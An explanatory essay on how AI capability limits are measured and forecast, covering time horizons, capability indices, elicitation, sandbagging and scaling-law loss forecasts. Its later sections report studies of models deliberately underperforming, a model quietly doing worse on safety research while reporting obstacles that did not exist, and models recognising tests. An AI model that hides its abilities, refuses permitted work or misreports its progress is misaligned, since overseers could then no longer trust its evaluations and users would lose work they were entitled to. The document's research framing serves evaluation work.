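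Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. METR found that 80% of individual timings were within about a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and that researchers' estimates were less accurate. The lengths of the tasks that look longest are therefore probably overestimated on average, which makes the best models' 50% horizons somewhat too long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

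A single horizon also hides differences between fields. In the invented example, the combined horizon is 2 hours, but separate fits give about 5.5 hours for coding and 45 minutes for data analysis.

METR's own results are similarly uneven. Its November tests included some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newer models were improving, however. On the design task, Claude Opus 5.5 and similar models were "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

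METR's main tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how coding agents performed on real research tasks that the company's staff gave them. In October 2026, the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A rough calculation, which fits a logistic curve through these two points with each placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting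 for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes for Google. The 80% horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer.

Part of this gap arises because METR's human times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the particular area could be as much as ten times faster. Naam attributes the remaining factor of three or four to the messiness of real work. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded in 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A horizon of 27 hours is therefore good evidence about well-specified software tasks with checkable answers, but weak evidence about how long a model can work unsupervised in an office.

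### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's measure needs tasks with human times, which most benchmarks lack. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which the research group Epoch AI maintains, uses ordinary benchmark scores instead and puts models on one scale even if they have never taken the same test. It borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

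$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer searches for the values of all three that best reproduce the known scores.

Suppose that an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 120 and a hard one has 150, both with α = 0.1. Models with capabilities of 130, 150 and 170 would then score 73%, 95% and 99% on the easy benchmark, and 12%, 50% and 88% on the hard one. The hard benchmark distinguishes the two stronger models much better than the easy one does. The fit can also compare an old model that took only the easy benchmark with a new one that took only the hard one, as long as a middling model took both.

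The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so the zero point and unit size are arbitrary. When Epoch launched the index, it fixed both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2.

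The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian news site iXBT, reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. The two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so the difference between them is not clear evidence that progress has sped up.

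Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By this rule, the step from 169 to 174 would equal one doubling, and a normal year's gain would equal nearly three. The rule comes from models that METR has tested, so it is subject to the weaknesses of METR's tasks.

The index measures the limit of a model's ability only at the level of whole benchmarks. A model with an index of 160 should score above half on benchmarks with a difficulty below 160 and below half on harder ones. This helps identify surprising results, such as a very low score on a benchmark that looks easy for the model. But the index can't be used to predict which questions the model will fail or whether a new prompt would help, and it will be too low if the published scores came from weak elicitation.

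The index's main simplification is to reduce all of a model's ability to a single number. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at law can have the same index as one with the opposite profile. The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. In its analysis of whether progress has sped up, Epoch AI warns that reinforcement learning suits tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that other tasks may not have improved as fast. It wants to add more benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics. Until those make up a larger share, a rise in the index is better evidence of progress in programming and mathematics than in areas such as negotiation or medical judgment.

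### Demand-level profiles

Neither a time horizon nor an index shows whether a model will succeed on a particular new question, and average scores don't help much either. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, but that average doesn't show how much better its chances are on the easiest problem than on the hardest. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to predict individual results by describing what each question requires.

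The rubrics cover 18 kinds of demand that a question can place on a model. Eleven are cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five are areas of knowledge, such as natural science. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. Each rubric runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above", with three sample questions for each level. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes might get 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate score records how hard the answer is to guess, since a multiple-choice question is easier than an open one on the same material.

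A language model used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, giving 289,944 ratings. The researchers checked its ratings against people's, then tested 15 language models on the questions. For each model and each of the 18 kinds of demand, they plotted the success rate against the demand level and used the curve to calculate an ability score, roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time. A model's 18 scores make up its profile.

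The evaluator makes a prediction by comparing the model's profile with the question's. In the paper's simplified example, which uses four abilities, a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because its second ability is two levels too low. The comparison also shows why the model would fail, which neither of the other measures can do.

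For more exact predictions, the researchers trained a small program called an assessor to estimate the chance of success from the demand levels. It did better than assessors that worked from a numerical summary of the question's wording or from a fine-tuned language model, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were not in its training data. This matters for measuring limits because evaluators usually want to know about work outside any benchmark.

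The profiles also show why scores differ. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models trained to reason at length were better at logic, quantitative problems and understanding other minds. Many benchmarks measured something other than what their designers intended, or lacked questions at some levels of difficulty. Some were hard only because they combined many simple steps in one question. For example, a model that gets single additions right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time.

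Rating the questions once also means later tests can use fewer of them. *Scales++* (2025) has OpenAI's GPT-4o rate questions on 16 of the scales, then uses the ratings to choose smaller sets.

These profiles have limits. The scales are based on psychologists' categories of human ability, but a model may fail for reasons outside those categories, such as how its tokenizer splits a word. The simple comparison also assumes that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. Most importantly, the ratings describe single questions. A model may fail a two-day programming job even if every step is well within its profile, because small errors add up or because it loses track of its plan. The current rubrics also group together everything from level 5 upwards, so they can't show the limit of a model that passes most of those questions.

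## Telling a real limit from a failed measurement

An evaluator learns more about a model's limits from a success than from a failure. If a model finds a security flaw and a program confirms the flaw is real, the model can find flaws of that kind, at least sometimes. If it finds nothing, the evaluator knows only that one way of using it did not work on that occasion. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because a prompt nobody has found might bring it out.

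The definition of the capability limit makes this asymmetry precise. Let S be all the known ways of using model M within a budget, and T the smaller set that the evaluator tried. For tasks of difficulty d,

$$\max_{s\in T} p(M,d,s)\ \le\ \max_{s\in S} p(M,d,s)$$

Test results give a lower bound on a model's ability, because the model may be able to do more than it shows in testing. An upper bound needs a further argument that the difference between measured performance and ability, known as the elicitation gap, is small. To make that argument, an evaluator has to rule out explanations for a failure other than a lack of ability. The easiest one to check is chance.

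### Too few tries

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each independent try. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After seeing n failures, an evaluator can reject, at 95% confidence, every value of p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For n = 30 the exact bound is 9.5%, so thirty straight failures are compatible with a true success rate of nearly one in ten. Lowering the bound below 1% takes 299 straight failures, and lowering it below 0.1% takes 2,995.

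The model in the earlier example solves a problem in 2% of its tries, so it has an 87% chance of at least one success in a hundred. It also has a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of failing all thirty of an evaluator's tries. The evaluator could easily report no sign of an ability that someone with a hundred tries would probably find.

Both calculations assume that the tries are independent and that p applies to a single task. If a model's 2% is an average over many tasks, the model may always solve one task in fifty and never solve the others, so a hundred tries at one of the others would all fail. Tries are not independent if they fail for the same reason. If a tool the model needs is broken, for example, every try will fail, and three hundred failures are no more informative than one.

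Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, measured how much benchmarks miss when they test one model once. They ran 21 models ten times on each question in 16 benchmarks. The best single model on each benchmark scored 82.4% on average. Choosing the most suitable model for each question would raise this to 88.8%, and accepting a correct answer from any of the 21 models' ten tries would raise it to 95.2%. The paper's headline figure, an 82% reduction in errors, is the average of the reductions on each benchmark. The average error rate fell by 73%, from 17.6% to 4.8%.

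These numbers describe a pool of models with a perfect and free judge, so they are not the limit of any one model. A perfect judge also rewards guessing. The pool reached 100% on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, but random guessing with 210 tries would also reach 100%. The result on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents do multi-step work on a command line, is more informative because guessing rarely helps. The score there rose from 40.8% to 74.2%, while the average cost per task rose from $2.61 to about $123.

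Picking the best of many models inflates a score through luck, just as picking the best of many prompts does. On the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, choosing the best model for each question seemed to give 53.6%, but the score fell to 49.1% after Fowler and colleagues corrected for lucky runs.

### Weak methods

Extra tries with a bad prompt mostly produce more bad answers, so the evaluator also has to estimate how much better methods would improve the score. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) expressed this gain in training compute. They looked up the score of a model trained with compute C and given some improvement, then estimated the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to match it. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain.

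Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so adding tools helped as much as increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt was equivalent to an increase of more than 26-fold on one set of language tasks, and asking for step-by-step reasoning was equivalent to more than 9-fold on many benchmarks. Most of the techniques studied were equivalent to more than 5-fold, and the fine-tuning they needed typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

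Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and were not very confident in any single estimate. The estimates are also mainly of historical interest now. Leading models in 2026 routinely reason step by step and use tools, so an ordinary test already includes much of what those techniques added.

The UK AI Security Institute has newer figures. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gains in percentage points.

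| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Extended budget | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
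| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The last two columns overlap, so adding them would double-count. The gains from larger budgets varied greatly between models. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, each worth about 8 points.

To decide whether a score had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues calculated its rate of growth at the end of the budget B:

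$$g = \frac{y(B)-y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

where y is the score in per cent. If a model scores 40.0% with 5 million tokens and 40.2% with 10 million, g is 0.2/0.301, or about 0.7 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. They counted anything below 1 as a plateau. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models in a separate set of hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million. Their scores are lower bounds even for the method the researchers used.

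A plateau may also result from the test procedure. On HealthBench, giving the models more tokens than the usual budget added almost nothing, but letting them submit more than once raised the share of conversations in which they reached the pass mark by 14 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 9.3 points when the models got no feedback and 25.2 when they learned whether each answer was right. The 25.2-point gain is the relevant figure for a user who can check answers.

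The newer models generally gained more from large budgets. A budget that was large enough for last year's models may therefore understate what this year's models can do by a wider margin, even if the test is otherwise the same.

### Hidden abilities

Better prompts and more tokens will not help much if training has taught a model to perform below its ability. Researchers call this sandbagging when it hides what the model can do. To test whether evaluators could recover a hidden ability, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless given a password. The researchers could then use the password to confirm that the ability was still there. *The Elicitation Game* also used this design.

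Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single correct demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Demonstrations of one type of problem also tended to unlock other types, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password. When the researchers had only poor demonstrations but could grade answers, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability, unless the demonstrations were too poor.

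When the demonstrations were often wrong, or the model could not imitate them well, part of the ability stayed hidden no matter how many demonstrations the researchers used. This is a serious weakness for measuring the most capable models, because if a model can do something that no available person can, nobody can write a correct demonstration of it.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests, and another team had to identify them. Using prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. When allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly.

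Recovering the ability was much easier than detecting that a model was hiding it. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in both underperforming models. Prompting, training on other tasks, and training the models not to refuse did not reliably do so. The same fine-tuning sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Measuring only what a model can do does not require that proof, because the higher score is the better estimate whatever caused the lower one.

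The two underperforming models came from the same base, Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers had created the behaviour directly. A model that came to underperform in some other way might be harder to unlock. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports a way to recover abilities by editing a model's internal activity, but the method requires an honest version of the model for comparison, which an evaluator may not have. According to *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), several recent recovery methods work on password-locked models, but nobody has tried them on a type of test model that had largely resisted earlier methods. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that earlier test models were easy to unlock and built one that resisted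 prompting and some kinds of fine-tuning. Past recoveries may therefore not carry over to harder cases.

### Underperformance in ordinary use

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, one of its main models, did worse work on some tasks without telling the user, though nobody had set out to train it to do so. Its researchers had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One project on testing models for sabotage made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

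OpenAI checked this with pairs of coding tasks, whose design is described in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. The tasks in each pair had technically identical code and differed only in names, comments and documentation, which made one version look like research on AI safety and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

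Because the technical work was the same, a lack of skill cannot explain the difference. An evaluator who had seen only the safety version would have taken 10% as the model's level, even though changing a few labels raised the result to 16%. Running the same task under two descriptions takes little work and requires no theory of why the model holds back. However, this check does not detect a model that underperforms equally under both descriptions.

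OpenAI then looked for the cause by removing groups of runs from the comparison. The gap of 6 points fell to 5 without the open refusals, and to 4.7 without the runs where the model's written reasoning stated a decision to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 only when the researchers removed every run where the reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. Doubt was therefore associated with poor performance, but removing runs after the fact cannot show that one caused the other. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, according to passages that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. During reinforcement learning, the gap had grown from almost nothing.

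OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or influence decisions about its release, though it could not rule out motives that never appeared in the model's written reasoning. The simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious about work that resembles things it has learned to refuse, such as training another model to evade monitoring. For measurement, it is more worrying that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Tests of dangerous abilities consist of the kind of task that makes a cautious model hesitate, so its score could be too low even if its motives are harmless.

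Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found in 2025 that OpenAI's o4-mini explicitly reasoned about being in an evaluation in 0.9% of samples before training meant to reduce covert misbehaviour and in 5.5% after it. For o3, the rate rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. OpenAI also saw such reasoning increase in o3 and later models during reinforcement learning meant to improve their abilities.

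The news site Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra put such thoughts into words much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which led Apollo to give less weight to its own test results for Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of recognising tests, according to OpenAI safety documentation quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Most of this evidence comes from tests of how models behave, and it does not show that recognising a test lowers their scores on tests of ability. But it weakens the assumption that a model works the same way in a test as elsewhere. Evaluators can look for discrepancies, such as a model doing worse than its predecessor on one sensitive subject while improving on everything else. They can also compare test scores with the model's record in real work.

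### Faults in the test

Even a model performing at its best can get a misleading score if the test is too hard or too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that a single benchmark can miss even major differences between models, for instance when it is far too hard for all of them. A benchmark that is too easy becomes saturated, meaning that models solve nearly everything on it. A score of 99% shows that a model's limit is above the level of the test, but not how far above.

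Benchmark saturation has removed one of the simplest arguments that a model can't do something. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) notes that developers could once cite low scores on particular benchmarks as concrete upper bounds on a model's abilities. By early 2026, models were saturating even METR's time-horizon tasks. Harder tasks can restore the upper bound for a while, but they are slow and expensive to make.

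Broken tasks can make a saturated benchmark look unsaturated. If the answer key is wrong for 10 of 200 questions, a model that gets everything right scores 95%, and the remaining 5% looks like room for improvement. Someone has to read the failures to tell whether the model or the answer key is wrong. A checker that accepts wrong answers causes the opposite error by making the model seem able to do things it can't.

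Agents also face obstacles that have little to do with the ability being tested. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists refusals, infrastructure failures and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. It suggests letting a person help the agent past such obstacles when the purpose is to find the most it can do. The evaluator must then record the help, since an agent that needed help with a login page has not done the whole job alone.

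Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, makes scores too high. Suppose that a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions and would solve a share a of the rest. Its score is

$$\text{score} = c + (1-c)\,a$$

With c = 20% and a = 50%, the model scores 60%. An evaluator who knew c could easily recover a, but outsiders rarely know what a model has trained on. They can instead write new questions of the same difficulty after training has ended and see whether the score drops. Keeping part of a test secret allows a similar comparison if the public and secret parts are equally hard.

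Contamination undermines the rule that one success proves an ability, because the model may have memorised the answer. It has less effect on claims of inability. Failure on questions whose answers were probably in the training data is, if anything, stronger evidence of a limit.

A model can also improve at a whole type of test without having seen the questions. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* observes that a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on, and that some evaluation platforms also serve as reinforcement learning platforms. The resulting skill is real, but it may not extend to work with vague instructions and no automatic marking.

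### What a claim of inability must contain

A defensible claim includes the model version, the kind of task, the success rate it rules out and the methods the evaluator tried. An evaluator might write, "With a command line, 50 million tokens per attempt and fine-tuning on 20 correct demonstrations, this model solved none of 300 tasks drawn at random from the set, which puts its average success rate on such tasks below 1% at 95% confidence." The 300 comes from the formula for straight failures. The command line, token budget and fine-tuning define T, the set of methods to which the result applies.

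The evaluator also needs evidence that the test could have detected a success. The best evidence is that a skilled person, or another model, solved some of the tasks in the same environment with the same tools. Someone should also have read the failed attempts and fixed any trivial faults. The AI Security Institute asks its teams to exhaust the prompting techniques that might help and to report those that didn't work, which lets a reader judge how thorough the search was. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets. A score that stayed flat over the last few doublings of the budget supports a claim of inability much better than one still rising.

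The evaluator must state whose use of the model the claim covers. Testing with prompts and tools may be enough if the developer keeps the weights private and outsiders can only send requests. If the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune the model, so the evaluator has to fine-tune it too.

No finite search can prove that a model could never do something under any conditions. There are too many possible prompts to try them all, people keep inventing better methods, and an ability that 10,000 prompts failed to bring out might appear with the next one.

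A limited search can still support a limited claim, such as that nobody using these methods with this budget is likely to succeed. Evidence can confirm or refute this claim, and a decision about releasing a model often requires one like it. Someone who wants to misuse the model also has to search, usually with less money and expertise than the evaluator.

Evaluators can test the search on models with known hidden abilities and count how often it finds them. The formula for straight failures also applies here, with a missed ability in place of a solved task. Taylor and colleagues' fine-tuning recovered the ability in two models out of two, which is compatible with a miss rate as high as 78%. Putting the miss rate below 5% would take 59 recoveries in a row, and the result would hold only for models that hide their abilities in similar ways. Anyone relying on a claim that a model lacks an ability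 therefore has to leave a safety margin for methods the search did not include, and repeat the search when better ones appear.

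## Forecasting the training loss

Developers can forecast a planned model's pretraining loss better than any of its other properties. They train a series of small models in the same way as the planned one. The losses usually fall on a smooth curve, which developers can extend to a run hundreds or thousands of times larger. In a good recent test, every forecast was within one percent of the actual loss. Such forecasts assume that the training method, the data and the test text stay the same, but leading developers keep changing all three.

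### The formula

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and colleagues showed that a language model's loss falls smoothly as its parameters, data and compute grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the version that most forecasters use in 2022:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from using a finite model, which can't capture every pattern in the text. B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

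Hoffmann's fit gave a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With these values, multiplying the number of parameters by ten cuts the model term to 46% of its size, and multiplying the amount of data by ten cuts the data term to 52%. Enlarging only the model does not change the data term, so the loss soon levels off.

A developer with a fixed compute budget C has to divide it between the two, since C is roughly 6ND. The loss is lowest where aA/Nᵃ equals bB/Dᵇ, and solving for N and D gives

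$$N_{\text{best}} \propto C^{\,b/(a+b)}, \qquad D_{\text{best}} \propto C^{\,a/(a+b)}, \qquad L_{\text{best}} = E + K\,C^{-ab/(a+b)}$$

where K is a constant. With Hoffmann's exponents, the best model size grows as C to the power 0.45 and the best amount of data as C to the power 0.55, so the two should grow at nearly the same rate.

This corrected the advice of the 2020 study. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending a tenfold increase in compute on a model about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about threefold. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had taken losses for short runs from the middle of longer ones, before the learning rate had come down, which made training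 on less data look worse than it was. To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and used about the same training compute but far less data.

Developers now often depart from this optimum because a smaller model is cheaper to run. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that leading models train on up to 100 times more data than Hoffmann's rule recommends for their size. A forecaster can still use the formula with N and D for such a model. The shorter formula, which needs only C, is valid only if the small runs divide their compute between model size and data by the same rule as the planned run.

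### From small runs to a forecast

The forecaster first fixes the recipe, meaning the architecture, tokenizer, data mixture and rules for setting the learning rate at each size. The forecaster then trains small models at compute budgets spread over several powers of ten and measures their final losses on the same held-out text. Each budget needs several runs, because a badly tuned small model would distort the curve. The next fit uses all but the largest runs, and the forecaster checks whether the fitted formula predicts those. If it does, the forecaster extends the curve to the planned budget.

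The table shows an invented case in which the losses follow the curve

$$L(C) = 1.7 + 1.3\left(\frac{C}{10^{20}}\right)^{-0.1}$$

| Training compute (FLOP) | Use | Loss | Part above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | fit | 3.76 | 2.06 |
| 10¹⁹ | fit | 3.34 | 1.64 |
| 10²⁰ | fit | 3.00 | 1.30 |
| 10²¹ | check | 2.73 | 1.03 |
| 10²³ | forecast | 2.35 | 0.65 |
| 10²⁴ | forecast | 2.22 | 0.52 |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10⁻⁰·¹, or 0.79, so halving it takes about a thousand times more compute. Going from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP lowers the loss by only 0.13.

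In practice the forecaster doesn't know the floor and has to infer it from how the curve bends. Three runs at evenly spaced powers of ten are just enough:

$$E = \frac{L_1L_3 - L_2^2}{L_1 + L_3 - 2L_2}$$

Fitting the exact losses from the curve gives a floor of 1.70, but fitting the rounded losses in the table gives 1.56. Rounding changes each loss by at most 0.005, and repeating a small run with a different random seed can easily change its loss by as much. The error in the forecast is much smaller than the error in the floor. The curve with the wrong floor still passes the check, predicting 2.72 for the check run instead of 2.73. At 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10,000 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, it predicts 2.18 instead of 2.22, an error of only 2%. Using many more than three runs reduces the error further.

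### Two forecasts checked against the result

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) describes the most famous forecast of this kind, which predicted GPT-4's final loss on company code that was not in the training data. OpenAI's researchers fitted a curve with a floor, of the same form as in the example, to the losses of models trained with at most about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the forecast. OpenAI withheld the model's size and training compute, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation.

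In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) tested a loss forecast and published all the numbers. Their models sort jets, the sprays of particles from collisions in an accelerator, into 210 categories; they are not language models. The researchers fitted Hoffmann's formula to 136 combinations of compute budget and model size, with each run using at most 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. For each combination, they tried several learning rates and random seeds and kept the run with the lowest loss. They then trained five larger models, the largest using 113 times as much compute as any run in the fit.

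| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

The average error was 0.26% of the total loss, but this percentage makes the forecast look better than it is because the loss changes so little between models. From the smallest of the five models to the largest, the formula predicted that the loss would fall by 0.0240, 13% less than the measured fall of 0.0276. That is still a good forecast, and it measures the formula against the reduction in loss that developers pay for when they buy more compute.

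Uslu and colleagues point out that earlier scaling studies of jets had only fitted curves to completed runs. *SensOFormer* (2026), which applies the same kind of formula to models of particle accelerators, reports a typical error of just 0.0004, but on the runs used for the fit. An error measured this way shows that the formula has the right shape within the range studied, but not how far beyond that range the curve holds.

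### New data and new recipes

The constants in the formula apply only to one training recipe and one kind of data. In the jet study, the data exponent b was 0.059, compared with Hoffmann's 0.28 for text, so adding data lowered the loss far more slowly. Under the usual rule for language models, one parameter for every twenty tokens, the full collection of jets would have called for a model of about 50 million parameters. The fitted curve gave a best size of 100,000 or fewer. Uslu and colleagues treat that figure as an order of magnitude only, but using the constants from language would clearly have led to a model that was far too large.

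Data for language models has also improved a lot. Patel and Han compared the effects of better data and better model design by taking a published model recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then training models on different combinations of the two. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The early text came only from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while later collections covered much more of the web and filtered it more carefully. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, using the newer data was equivalent to having 12 times more compute, and using the newer design was equivalent to having 3.7 times more.

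They measured this with ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of loss, because comparing losses would have favored models whose training text resembled the test text. The benchmark scores are noisier, and the models were tiny by current standards. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, since a large model has room to learn from mediocre text too. They also think that better design helped mainly by making very large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, and a comparison of small models misses this. The 12-to-3.7 split may therefore not hold for the largest models.

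The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives roughly 44 times over six years, or about 1.9 times a year. On the invented curve, a forecaster who ignored one year of this progress would predict a loss of 2.35 at 10²³ FLOP, but the real run would reach 2.31. After six years, a real run with the same compute would reach 2.15, which is lower than the old recipe could reach with ten times the compute.

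Some improvements come much faster. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on the same hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Part of that gain comes from faster code, which shortens a run but doesn't change the loss it reaches with a given number of operations. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic, a small AI company, describes matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model with public weights, using about 50 times fewer operations. A forecast from DeepSeek's curve would have put Magic's loss far too high.

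A developer who changes the recipe can train a new series of small models and fit a new curve. But a recipe that does better at small scale may do worse at large scale. Suppose the loss of a second recipe follows 1.7 + 1.2(C/10²⁰)⁻⁰·⁰⁸. At 10²⁰ FLOP its loss is 2.90, lower than the first recipe's 3.00. The curves cross at about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and at 10²⁴ the second recipe's loss is higher, at 2.27 against 2.22. The developer therefore has to compare how fast the two curves fall as well as their losses at small scale.

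### Different tokenizers, test texts and floors

A tokenizer that cuts text into fewer, longer tokens leaves more to predict in each one, so the average loss per token goes up even if the model's predictions are equally good. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggests comparing developers by bits per byte instead, in a statement that thezvi quotes. The conversion is

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{\ln 2}\times\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}}$$

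A model with a loss of 0.8 and tokens that average four bytes predicts the text as well as a model with a loss of 1.0 and tokens that average five bytes. Both average 0.29 bits per byte, although the second model's loss is 25% higher.

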